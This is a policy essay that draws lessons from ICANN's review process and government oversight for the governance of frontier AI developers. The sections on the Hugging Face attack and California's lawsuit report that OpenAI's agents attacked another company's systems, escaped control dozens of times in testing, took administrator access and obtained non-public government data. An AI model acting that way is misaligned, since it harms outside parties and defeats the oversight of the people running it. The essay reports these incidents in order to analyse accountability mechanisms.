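Bekele's strongest evidence is her own case. In July 2015, after the ruling, the board told staff to resume evaluating the application from her organisation, DotConnectAfrica, according to Domain Mondo (2015). When DotConnectAfrica later tried to sue, it ran into judicial estoppel, a doctrine that can stop a party from taking opposite positions in two cases. By Bekele's account, its lawyers had truthfully told the IRP panel that it had no other forum. She says evidence of staff misconduct and corruption therefore never reached a trial. These remain her allegations, but DotConnectAfrica gave up its route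 to court and got too little from the review, which is a real problem for a process that is supposed to replace a lawsuit.

She is partly right about the case she calls .registry. Dot Registry, a Kansas company, had applied for .inc, .llc and .llp as a representative of a community, which would have given it priority over rival applicants. An outside firm scored its applications far too low to qualify for that priority. Domain Incite reports that ICANN's staff wrote notes in the margins of the firm's drafts, and that some of those notes ended up in the final decisions.

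The panel ordered ICANN to pay Dot Registry $235,294.37, but it declined to decide whether the company deserved priority and made no recommendation about what the board should do next, according to ICANN's *Further Consideration of the Dot Registry IRP Final Declaration* (2016). The board accepted the payment and ordered one of its committees to reconsider the company's complaints. It also ordered an investigation of the scoring, which found that the firm had applied the rules consistently. But according to Domain Incite, by then Dot Registry had apparently stopped pursuing the matter at ICANN, and the applicants had settled the contests for all three domains through private auctions. Bekele's statement that the applications are "still denied" omits the auctions.

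Her account of .persiangulf mistakenly describes the claimant in the .gcc case, a company that turned out to have been dissolved in Bahrain. The .persiangulf claimant was the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab states that call the Persian Gulf the Arabian Gulf and wanted ICANN to refuse the domain. It won in October 2016, and the panel later awarded it $107,924.16 in costs.

ICANN's *Further Consideration of the Gulf Cooperation Council Independent Review Process Final Declarations* (2018) sets out the board's objections to that ruling. For example, the panel had faulted the board for not reading the minutes of a GAC meeting, and the board replied that the GAC published them two months after the board's decision. The board also thought that more talks with the governments could still help, which the panel had denied. After the talks, a board committee recommended refusing the application.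 Domain Name Wire reports that the board formally rejected it in October 2018, so the winner of the review got the outcome it wanted, but two years late.

In the .gcc case, a company called GCCIX filed its claim in June 2021. The arbitrator dismissed the case because GCCIX had lost its registration in Bahrain in August 2018, according to Murphy (2025), in *ICANN wins IRP because complainant literally doesn't exist*. ICANN (2024) asked for a dismissal on this ground in February 2024, which contradicts Bekele's statement that nobody noticed for eight years. But the request came 32 months after the claim, so she has a point about poor checks. She puts the panel's fees at over $274,000, and no panel ever judged the merits.

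A better example than the one Bekele used is Asia Green, a Turkish company that had applied for .halal and .islam. It won its case and was awarded $93,918.83, but the board reviewed the objections again and refused both domains in October 2018.

All these rulings for claimants came from the old process, so .web is a better test of the 2016 rules. Afilias, the second-highest bidder for .web behind a company backed by Verisign, argued that the winning bid broke the rules. It asked the panel to cancel that bid and award .web to Afilias. The panel found unanimously that ICANN had failed to apply its policies "objectively and fairly", but it sent the decision back to ICANN. The ruling left ICANN with $1,198,493 in costs and $450,000 in fees, according to Domain Incite's *web ruling hands Afilias a chance, Verisign a problem*. In 2026 Verisign was talking about launching .web that year.

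Sending a decision back can be reasonable. Courts often do so after finding that a public body ignored evidence, because the person who complained may still not deserve the licence. Nine companies had applied for .llc, and the panel that reviewed Dot Registry's complaint had not heard the case for the other eight. But those who win a review against ICANN have to return to the same board that treated them unfairly. A panel could give them a better chance by setting a deadline, listing the evidence the board must consider, and requiring directors who took no part in the first decision to make the second.

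A deadline would also have helped Namecheap, which sells domain names. It challenged ICANN's removal of price caps from .org and other domains, and a panel ruled in December 2022. Almost two years later, the board was still considering the panel's recommendations. Namecheap brought a second case but dropped it in November 2025, with each side paying its own costs (Murphy, 2026, *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps*).

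### What rules could an AI panel apply?

An AI developer could write a similar process into its charter. But if the charter only promised to benefit humanity, arbitrators would have little basis for deciding whether the board had violated it, and three lawyers are unlikely to know better than the directors what benefits humanity most.

The results of the IRP suggest that rules about procedure would be more useful. For example, a charter could require that:

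- directors read the safety committee's written report before they approve a release
- an outside evaluator tests the same version that customers will get, with the same safeguards
- anyone who overrules a safety warning from staff records the reasons
- the company gives 60 days' notice before it weakens its safety policy

A panel could check most of these steps from documents in a few days. But directors could follow every step and still release a dangerous model, so the charter also needs a few firm limits, such as a ban on releasing any model that has failed a specified test. A panel could apply such a limit without judging the future of AI.

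If a developer appealed against an AI oversight body's report, the body would be easier to review. An independent panel could check whether the body had applied its published criteria equally, stayed within its mandate and disclosed conflicts of interest.

### Who could bring a claim before anyone is hurt?

Hugging Face could have met ICANN's test for a claimant, because OpenAI's agents attacked its systems. But a review that starts after the damage is of limited use, and before a release, it may be impossible to identify anyone who has been harmed.

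ICANN solved this problem for the Empowered Community by treating the Community as harmed by every violation. A developer's charter could give the same status to a few named claimants, such as the members of its safety committee, its external evaluators and an independent public-interest organisation. Employees could take their concerns to one of these claimants in confidence instead of having to sue their employer.

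Competitors are a harder case because they understand the technology and may notice violations that others miss, but they also gain if a rival's product is late. The charter could let them submit evidence but not start a case before a release. The panel should also check on the first day that the claimant legally exists. This check would have saved ICANN and GCCIX a great deal of money.

### Secret evidence and early rulings

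ICANN's review panels decide solely on material from the parties, and the notes that helped Dot Registry came from inside ICANN's evaluation process. An outsider complaining about an AI model would usually know even less than someone complaining about ICANN, so the panel would need the power to demand test results, internal warnings and board meeting records.

ICANN's rules let a panel keep trade secrets confidential as long as this does not materially interfere with the openness of the case. An AI panel would need stronger protection for some evidence, such as a method for bypassing safeguards against biological weapons. The arbitrators could read this material in a secure room with their own technical expert. If the claimant were not allowed to see it, an independent lawyer with permission could see it and argue on the claimant's behalf. The panel would publish its reasons without the dangerous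 details. This is less fair to the claimant than an open hearing, but much better than leaving the evidence out.

Speed is the biggest obstacle. A six-month review would be too slow for many model releases, and one that took 22 months, as some have, would be useless. The panel would have to be ready before any dispute began, which ICANN's was not, and it would have to answer narrow questions.

Suppose a developer must announce each major release 30 days ahead. Claimants get seven days to object. An emergency arbitrator then has five days to decide whether to order a freeze, and the full panel has the remaining 18 to rule on whether the company followed its charter. Eighteen days may be enough to apply rules like those listed above, but a dispute about how dangerous the model is would take much longer.

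ICANN's test for a freeze would work well if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards. If the model will run only on the company's servers, the company could argue that it can withdraw the model at any time. Withdrawing it would not undo an attack that had already happened, so the charter should name such attacks as irreparable harm. The charter should also state that a freeze is an order. ICANN's bylaws are vague about this, because one clause lets a panel recommend a pause while another refers to injunctive relief.

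The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so the notice period would also have to cover risky tests and use inside the company.

### California's lawsuit

Governments currently have much more power than any private panel to examine what AI developers have done. In early August 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all material about the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into the risks from OpenAI's models.

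Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. One is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. The other is that its conduct was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or endangered a considerable number of people.

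The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that agents gained administrator access to important internal systems at OpenAI.

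OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. Bonta said OpenAI had not answered his detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times. No court had ruled on the allegations when Bonta filed the suit.

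Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests models, and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both defendants liable, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count many more violations, for instance by treating misleading statements separately. Even so, an order to change its testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

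The lawsuit does not depend on the agreement that Bonta and OpenAI signed in 2025. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit that agreement, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition had no power to make him do so. Public Citizen and several other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California filed its lawsuit, and asked for a halt to further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. Private groups like these may first have to convince the court that they have a right to sue.

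### Delaware and the Federal Trade Commission

Delaware has also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The news came on 2 November, about a year after the state approved the recapitalisation. The subpoena lets Delaware obtain information that OpenAI's critics have been unable to get, though it is not an accusation. The state set conditions for its approval, so it has a particular interest in whether the nonprofit really supervises the company.

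The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break their public promises, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer advertised that it never released a model without outside testing, and then secretly released one without it, the FTC could bring a case without any new AI law.

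The FTC has long used this power to enforce privacy promises. Facebook agreed to an FTC order in 2012 after the agency accused it of breaking such promises, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating that order. The FTC usually cannot seek civil penalties for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek them if a company violates an order that resulted from one. Its authority generally doesn't cover genuine nonprofits, so it could act against OpenAI's company more easily than against the Foundation.

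In effect, the FTC can make a published safety policy enforceable in court. But the company writes the policy and can usually change it for the future. A promise to take safety seriously is also too vague for anyone to prove that the company broke it.

### What a state can do and a panel cannot

A state can investigate a developer that never agreed to arbitration, demand documents from other businesses, and ask a court to impose penalties and order changes. If the developer disobeys, the court can punish it for contempt. A private panel, by contrast, gets its authority from the developer's agreement, and shareholders may be able to withdraw that authority unless the agreement also binds them.

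A panel can enforce duties that aren't in any law. Suppose a developer's charter requires its directors to read an outside evaluation before each release, and they approve a model without one. If nobody is hurt and the company never mentioned the rule to its customers, an attorney general might have no case, but a panel could find a violation within weeks and send the release back to the directors before the model reached the public.

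A claimant also doesn't need a politician's support to bring a complaint before a panel. The Gulf Cooperation Council had no electoral influence in California, but it brought its own case against ICANN and won. An Australian agency whose data an AI model had taken could also bring its own case if the developer's charter allowed it.

A developer could therefore adopt a panel without weakening the state if the charter says plainly that arbitration does not limit any government's right to investigate or sue. The charter should also let claimants go to court over anything the panel cannot remedy. Otherwise, a claimant could win in arbitration, get no useful remedy and then find, as Bekele says her organisation did, that the arguments that helped them before the panel prevented a court from hearing their case.

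## Ruling out a government successor

NTIA announced in March 2014 that it would reject any plan for a government or intergovernmental body to take over its role in overseeing the IANA functions. That ban has held for ten years. A similar ban would be harder to keep for AI. IANA hardly ever needs to force anyone to do anything, but overseeing AI companies may require legal enforcement, which governments can already pursue on their own. California, for example, could sue OpenAI without anyone's permission.

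### What NTIA wanted to avoid

The obvious candidate to replace NTIA was the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and telephone standards. At an ITU conference in Dubai in December 2012, Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments equal rights to manage Internet names and addresses. They withdrew the proposal, but the conference still split over the final treaty, which 89 states signed and 55, including the United States, did not. A year earlier, India had suggested that a UN committee of 50 governments oversee Internet policy.

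NTIA had a practical reason to refuse a successor run by governments. It answered routine requests to change the root zone within 24 hours, whereas governments that disagree can take years to settle on a text. It also had reason to fear that a committee of states would trade root zone changes for concessions on other subjects, or use the registries to punish a country or silence a critic.

The ban suited the United States as well. In 2012 both houses of Congress had passed, without opposition, a resolution in favour of an Internet free from government control, so Washington would not have accepted a plan to give the registries to the UN. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 about American surveillance made the US role harder to defend abroad. Handing oversight to a community in which American companies and engineers were prominent allowed the government to give up its privileged role without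 passing any of it to Russia or China.

### One voice among five

ICANN's bylaws let governments advise but give them very little power to decide. Nobody whose main job is to shape policy for a government may serve as a director. The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) sends one liaison to the board, who can speak but not vote. All the governments together make up one of the five groups in the Empowered Community, and the five regional address registries make up another.

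The governments lose even that vote when the community challenges a board decision that follows the GAC's own consensus advice. Suppose the governments advise ICANN, with none of them objecting, to change a standard bylaw, and the board does so. The community can reject the change if at least three of its five groups support the rejection and no more than one objects. If the governments could vote, they would surely object to the rejection, and one more objection would save the change. Because they can't vote, three of the other four groups can reject the change even if the fourth objects.

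The effect is larger for decisions that normally need four supporters, such as rejecting a budget. If the governments were opposed, all four other groups would normally have to agree, but under the special rule three are enough. The lower number applies to recalling the whole board only if an independent review panel has found that the board broke the bylaws by following the advice, or if no such review is available.

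CCWG-Accountability reasoned that governments would otherwise get two chances to win. They could first make the board negotiate over their advice, and then help defeat the community's challenge. Nobody has yet had to apply the rule, because no challenge to a decision based on government advice has reached a vote.

### Why governments called this unequal

The 16 governments that objected to the outcome of Stress Test 18 also objected to this rule, and they had a good argument. The organisation that makes policy for generic domains has a stronger position than the GAC. The board needs more than two-thirds of its votes to reject a policy that the organisation adopted by a supermajority, but only 60% to reject consensus advice from governments. The community also cannot take such a policy to independent review unless the organisation agrees. The domain industry, which has many of the organisation's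 votes, can therefore help to block a challenge to its own work, while governments cannot take part in deciding whether to challenge their advice.

There are reasons to treat government advice and domain policy differently. A domain policy goes through public comment and may cover only certain subjects, but governments can advise on almost any matter of public policy, sometimes late in the process. Governments also have power that no domain company has. The EU's privacy law, for instance, forced ICANN to change its rules without the EU needing a vote in the Empowered Community.

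This answer works better for the EU than for a small state. Few companies would leave the European market to avoid a law, but ICANN and the large registries could probably ignore a law passed in Paraguay. A small state depends on the GAC for whatever influence it has, so the limits on the GAC weaken it more than they weaken the powerful governments NTIA was worried about.

### The government that stayed

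The United States kept a form of authority over ICANN that no other government could match. ICANN is still a California nonprofit headquartered in Los Angeles, so American courts can hear cases against it and American sanctions apply to it.

Even before the handover, an American court had decided what would happen to other countries' domains. Victims of terrorist attacks who had won judgments against Iran asked US courts to make ICANN give them Iran's domain, .ir, along with the domains of Syria and North Korea. A federal appeals court refused in August 2016, mainly because a transfer would hurt the many people who used those domains and had nothing to do with the attacks.

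The Work Stream 2 group that studied jurisdiction recommended that ICANN seek a general licence from the US Treasury so that sanctions would interfere less with its work. Brazil wanted ICANN to have some immunity from American law, so it rejected the group's report. Critics who thought a state should be able to restrain ICANN could later point to the .org sale, in which California's attorney general intervened.

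If ICANN had been immune from all courts, the Empowered Community would have lost its last means of enforcement. The community can remove directors only because a California court would enforce its decision, and claimants in independent review may need a court if ICANN ignores a ruling. So although the ban kept governments from running the registries, the new system still depended on a government's courts to enforce its rules.

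### When breaking the rules pays

IANA can do without a government's power to punish because a network that abandons the common root cuts itself off. Doing without that power is harder in ICANN's other work. Registrars, the companies that sell domain names to the public, earn the same fee from fraudsters as from legitimate customers, so they may profit by ignoring complaints. ICANN can cancel a registrar's accreditation, which the company needs to sell names in .com and other generic domains.

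In 2008 ICANN used this penalty against EstDomains, a registrar with a reputation for serving criminals. ICANN could end the contract because an Estonian court had convicted the company's president of credit card fraud and other crimes. ICANN, a private body, thus relied on a state to investigate him and establish his guilt.

A private AI oversight body would find it much harder to punish developers, because they don't need its accreditation to sell their models unless customers or a law require it. Suppose a developer could earn $300 million by releasing a model before outside tests are finished, and the body has a 50% chance of finding out. The penalty would have to exceed $600 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the body can only expel the company, and the bad publicity costs $100 million, the expected loss is $50 million, a sixth of the gain. These figures are invented,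 but the problem exists whenever releasing early is worth more to a developer than membership.

Competition for recruits may also give companies a reason to behave well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but his account is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce. This pressure probably works best for practices that recruits can see and that cost little compared with a lost product launch.

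Amodei himself doesn't think it is enough. In September, he acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. In the second essay, published on 30 November, he asked for legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

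Anthropic's plans support his argument. Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to help improve later ones. InfoCom reports that Anthropic intends to try a 14-day wait. A company can reasonably test a shorter period first, but the difference also suggests that a developer is less willing to accept a long wait when its competitors don't have to.

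### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are nevertheless planning a private body to set safety standards for the most advanced models. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. At the time, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the companies and the Trump administration might soon agree on something similar.

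The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the draft stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) points to a lack of support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

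The Standards Authority would lack government oversight for a very different reason than ICANN does. NTIA excluded governments on principle and spent more than two years making sure a community could do the work. The three AI companies wanted federal oversight, couldn't get it, and went ahead without it.

According to 李's account, the body would have four main jobs:

- supporting outside tests of models before developers release them
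- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

The working group has not decided whether the body should also run tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which like NTIA is part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want the body to add to CAISI's work, but nobody has settled how the two would divide the testing.

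If the body only set standards and accredited auditors, a successor could take over its work fairly easily. Replacing it would be much harder if it also tested models, because it would soon know things about the developers that no successor knew.

### Who would lead it, and who would belong

The group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. Its list includes Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific adviser, it has considered Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano. 李 adds that the group had not yet approached some of the people on the list, and that some may no longer be under consideration.

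A body with leaders from both parties might survive a change of government more easily. The scientific candidates have unusual expertise, but both could face conflicts of interest. METR tests developers' models, so it might need accreditation from a body that Barnes advised. Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. Helping to set the standards for OpenAI's tests would conflict with his shared responsibility for the company. Either candidate could avoid much of the conflict by leaving their other post or taking no part in certain decisions.

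Membership is more contentious. The founders do not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or the many developers of open-weight models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The Standards Authority would set the criteria for "frontier" models, so its founders would have a large say in which of their competitors had to comply.

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as agreeing that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to who writes them. He has a commercial interest in making this complaint, but an expensive test that Google can afford could keep a smaller rival out of the market.

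The founders could borrow part of the answer from ICANN and give smaller developers, independent researchers and customers a vote on the definition of a frontier model. This would make it harder for the founders to use the definition against a competitor. They would also have to publish the cost of compliance, so that everyone could see whether a standard was reducing a danger or only making it harder for companies to compete.

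### What the companies have confirmed

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The companies appear not to have announced a launch by early December. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a self-regulatory body on the FINRA model among ideas that people had floated. The Standards Authority is therefore best treated as a plan, with no confirmed leader, membership or power to enforce its rules.

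The signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Unless the Standards Authority starts very soon, the signatories will choose their auditors before it has accredited any. The Authority may then be reluctant to reject firms that its founders already use.

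### What FINRA has and the plan lacks

FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, which is presumably why it appeals to AI companies. But its powers come from federal law, and the SEC supervises it closely.

| | FINRA | The Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must join** | Nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public | Undecided, and no law requires anyone to |
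| **Who checks its rules** | The SEC, which must approve most important changes | No government body |
| **What it can do to a member** | Fine, suspend or expel it | Undecided |
| **Who hears an appeal** | The SEC, then a federal court | Undecided |

Expulsion from FINRA can end a brokerage firm's business because the firm can no longer serve the public, but an AI developer expelled from the Standards Authority could continue to sell the same models to the same customers. The founders could sign contracts with one another that set fines for breaking the rules, but a company that expected a large fine could refuse to sign or leave when its contract ended.

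If Congress gave an AI standards body power over developers like FINRA's power over brokerage firms, it would probably have to give a government agency the final decision, as the SEC has for FINRA. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not put Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, out of business by expelling it before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that a private body using power granted by law has to remain under a public one.

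In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Public oversight can also fail. Bernard Madoff ran a fraud for many years although the SEC had received detailed complaints about him, and he had held senior positions in the organisation that became FINRA. A private regulator and its government supervisor can both miss the same problem, particularly if each assumes the other has checked.

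A smaller proposal follows the supervised model more closely. The Long-Term Stock Exchange has filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The standards would require a yearly independent examination and public reports on a company's AI risk policies. A stock exchange has authority over the companies that list on it, and the SEC reviews its rules. But a developer that finds the rules too strict can list elsewhere. Anthropic chose Nasdaq for its share offering in November.

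### A regulator with legal powers

Amodei's five principles would give much of this work to the US government. Federal agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out mandatory tests, and developers would have to assess the risks of training and using models internally as well as releasing them publicly. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that followed the federal rules could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

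Dario Amodei has not given up on private standards entirely. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports his warning that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a little milder wording, that nobody should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution". That would leave room for a body like the Standards Authority alongside a law.

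Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why anyone should let Amodei shape the rules at all. He pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead may well benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. But this is a better reason to keep Amodei from enforcing the rules than to reject his argument for having them, which also supports restricting his own company.

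Senators from both parties have been working on a bill that would give the federal government a similar power to block unsafe models. The draft would also put a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Overriding those laws would make oversight worse if the federal regulator turned out to be weak, because the states have done most of the investigating so far.

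The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including a good number of Republicans, so a strict law remains uncertain.

The EU already has such powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined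 up to $1.5 billion. Even with only a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected fine would be $375 million, more than the $300 million gain in the earlier example.

The Commission's powers depend on a developer offering its model in Europe, so they may not cover a model that a company only tests in its American offices. This gap matters after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission could also hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of European businesses use.

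A national regulator like the one proposed in Australia would face the same problem with much less bargaining power. As of December 2025, the Australian government planned to rely mainly on existing laws and a new AI safety institute, so creating a regulator would be a large change. The regulator could set conditions for models sold in Australia, but if its rules were expensive to follow, a developer might leave such a small market or release its models there last. Australia would gain most by accepting test results from trusted regulators elsewhere and having its own staff work on problems those regulators had not studied.

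### Agreements among governments and companies

A group of countries has asked for the kind of government-led oversight for AI that NTIA ruled out for IANA. In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led a call for tighter control of frontier AI, which leaders from more than 30 mostly European countries signed. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reports. They also suggest exploring a new international institution that could set standards, help countries verify compliance and bring governments together when models reach certain levels of capability.

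The last of these tasks is the most promising for an intergovernmental body. If a model suddenly became able to attack power grids, governments would need to talk within hours, and they could agree beforehand on who calls the meeting. Deciding whether a model had passed a test would be much harder for them, because a state could defend a domestic developer or attack a foreign one. NTIA had feared that states would use the root zone in the same way.

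Verification would also require the consent of the countries where the developers are. A mostly European institution could inspect a company in San Francisco only if the company or the United States let it in.

The Paris declaration of November 2026 avoids part of this difficulty by including the companies. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The companies promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

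Cohere also signed, which supports its claim that it objects to who wrote the American plan rather than to common standards. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit reports that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce their promises. The six governments that took part added no power to punish. A company that broke its promises would embarrass them as well as itself, but it would otherwise face about the same consequences as under a purely private agreement.

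### A network instead of an overseer

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports most of the Finnish and Norwegian call but doubts the need for a single institution. He cites the example of the Internet, where the IETF, the regional registries and ICANN divide the work and none runs the whole network.

His best example comes from Internet security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that spread itself between computers, disrupted much of the Internet, and nobody was ready to coordinate the response. An emergency team, the CERT Coordination Center, started work soon afterwards, but it did not become a world authority. Countries, companies and universities set up their own teams. In 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect them, so any team that found a problem could warn the others.

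Komaitis wants AI safety institutes to develop in a similar way. A researcher in Nairobi might notice that a model mishandles a local language, a fault that a tester in Silicon Valley would miss. The institutes would share what they learned about incidents and use common methods, so that a lab in London could repeat a test from Singapore. No single organisation would control the knowledge needed to govern AI. Governments would still make the rules, while researchers and civil society would challenge both governments and companies.

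This would reduce a real danger, since a government can hardly regulate a developer if it has to ask that developer whether its model is safe. A network would also survive the capture or closure of one of its members. If a minister shut the British institute, the others could continue its work, whereas ICANN depended on a single contract with NTIA.

Komaitis recognises that AI is far more concentrated than the early Internet, and this is the main difficulty with his comparison. Security teams could examine the Morris worm because it was on their own computers. An institute in Nairobi can examine a closed model only if its developer grants access, and the developer might give good access to friendly institutes and very little to critical ones. He proposes accredited institutes with agreed forms of access to the models, but somebody would have to make the developers provide it.

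The members of FIRST also had a common enemy in whoever wrote the worm. An AI institute, by contrast, may find that a company's most profitable product is unsafe, and the company may disagree. The network could then publish twelve reports with the same conclusion, which would be much more convincing than one, but it still could not stop the release. Komaitis is right that governments should not depend on one overseer for their evidence, but at least one government needs the authority to act on it.

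### Should governments stay out?

The best argument for excluding governments is that they are not neutral about AI. They buy it for their armies and police, and they want their own companies to beat foreign competitors. They can also use safety as an excuse. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, citing national security, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. Even if the officials were right about the danger, outsiders could not tell whether the companies had made their models safer or just made concessions.

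Politicians may also have firm opinions before they see any evidence. President Trump has described warnings about AI as "hoaxes". An evaluator that depended on him for its budget would need unusual courage to confirm one of those warnings, and an evaluator under a president frightened of AI might exaggerate them. A private body with secure funding could publish the same result under either president. Foreign governments would also be more likely to trust it than a US government agency.

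The argument against excluding governments starts with a difference in the main danger. NTIA worried that governments would do too much with registries that already worked, while the greater danger with AI is that a company keeps doing something harmful because nobody can make it stop. Private rules also leave out people who have no contract with a developer. Hugging Face had not joined any system of self-regulation when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and members of such a system could not have accepted the risk on its behalf.

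This second argument seems stronger, but a law can also be badly designed. thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but worries that companies required to produce risk reports would write them only to comply. He complains that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. A government with the power to punish would still need independent people who know enough to recognise an empty report.

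Legislators could give governments the power to enforce decisions without letting them influence the evaluator's judgement. The law could set the penalties, guarantee an independent evaluator access to models, and let it publish its findings without a minister's approval. If the government ignored a finding, or blocked a model that had passed, it would have to publish its reasons and defend them in court.

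A slightly modified version of ICANN's rule about the governments' own advice would be useful here. A government that has paid for a model, or is using it in a war, has an interest in the result of the test. Its representatives could give evidence about that model, but they should not vote on the evaluator's budget or directors while the dispute continues.
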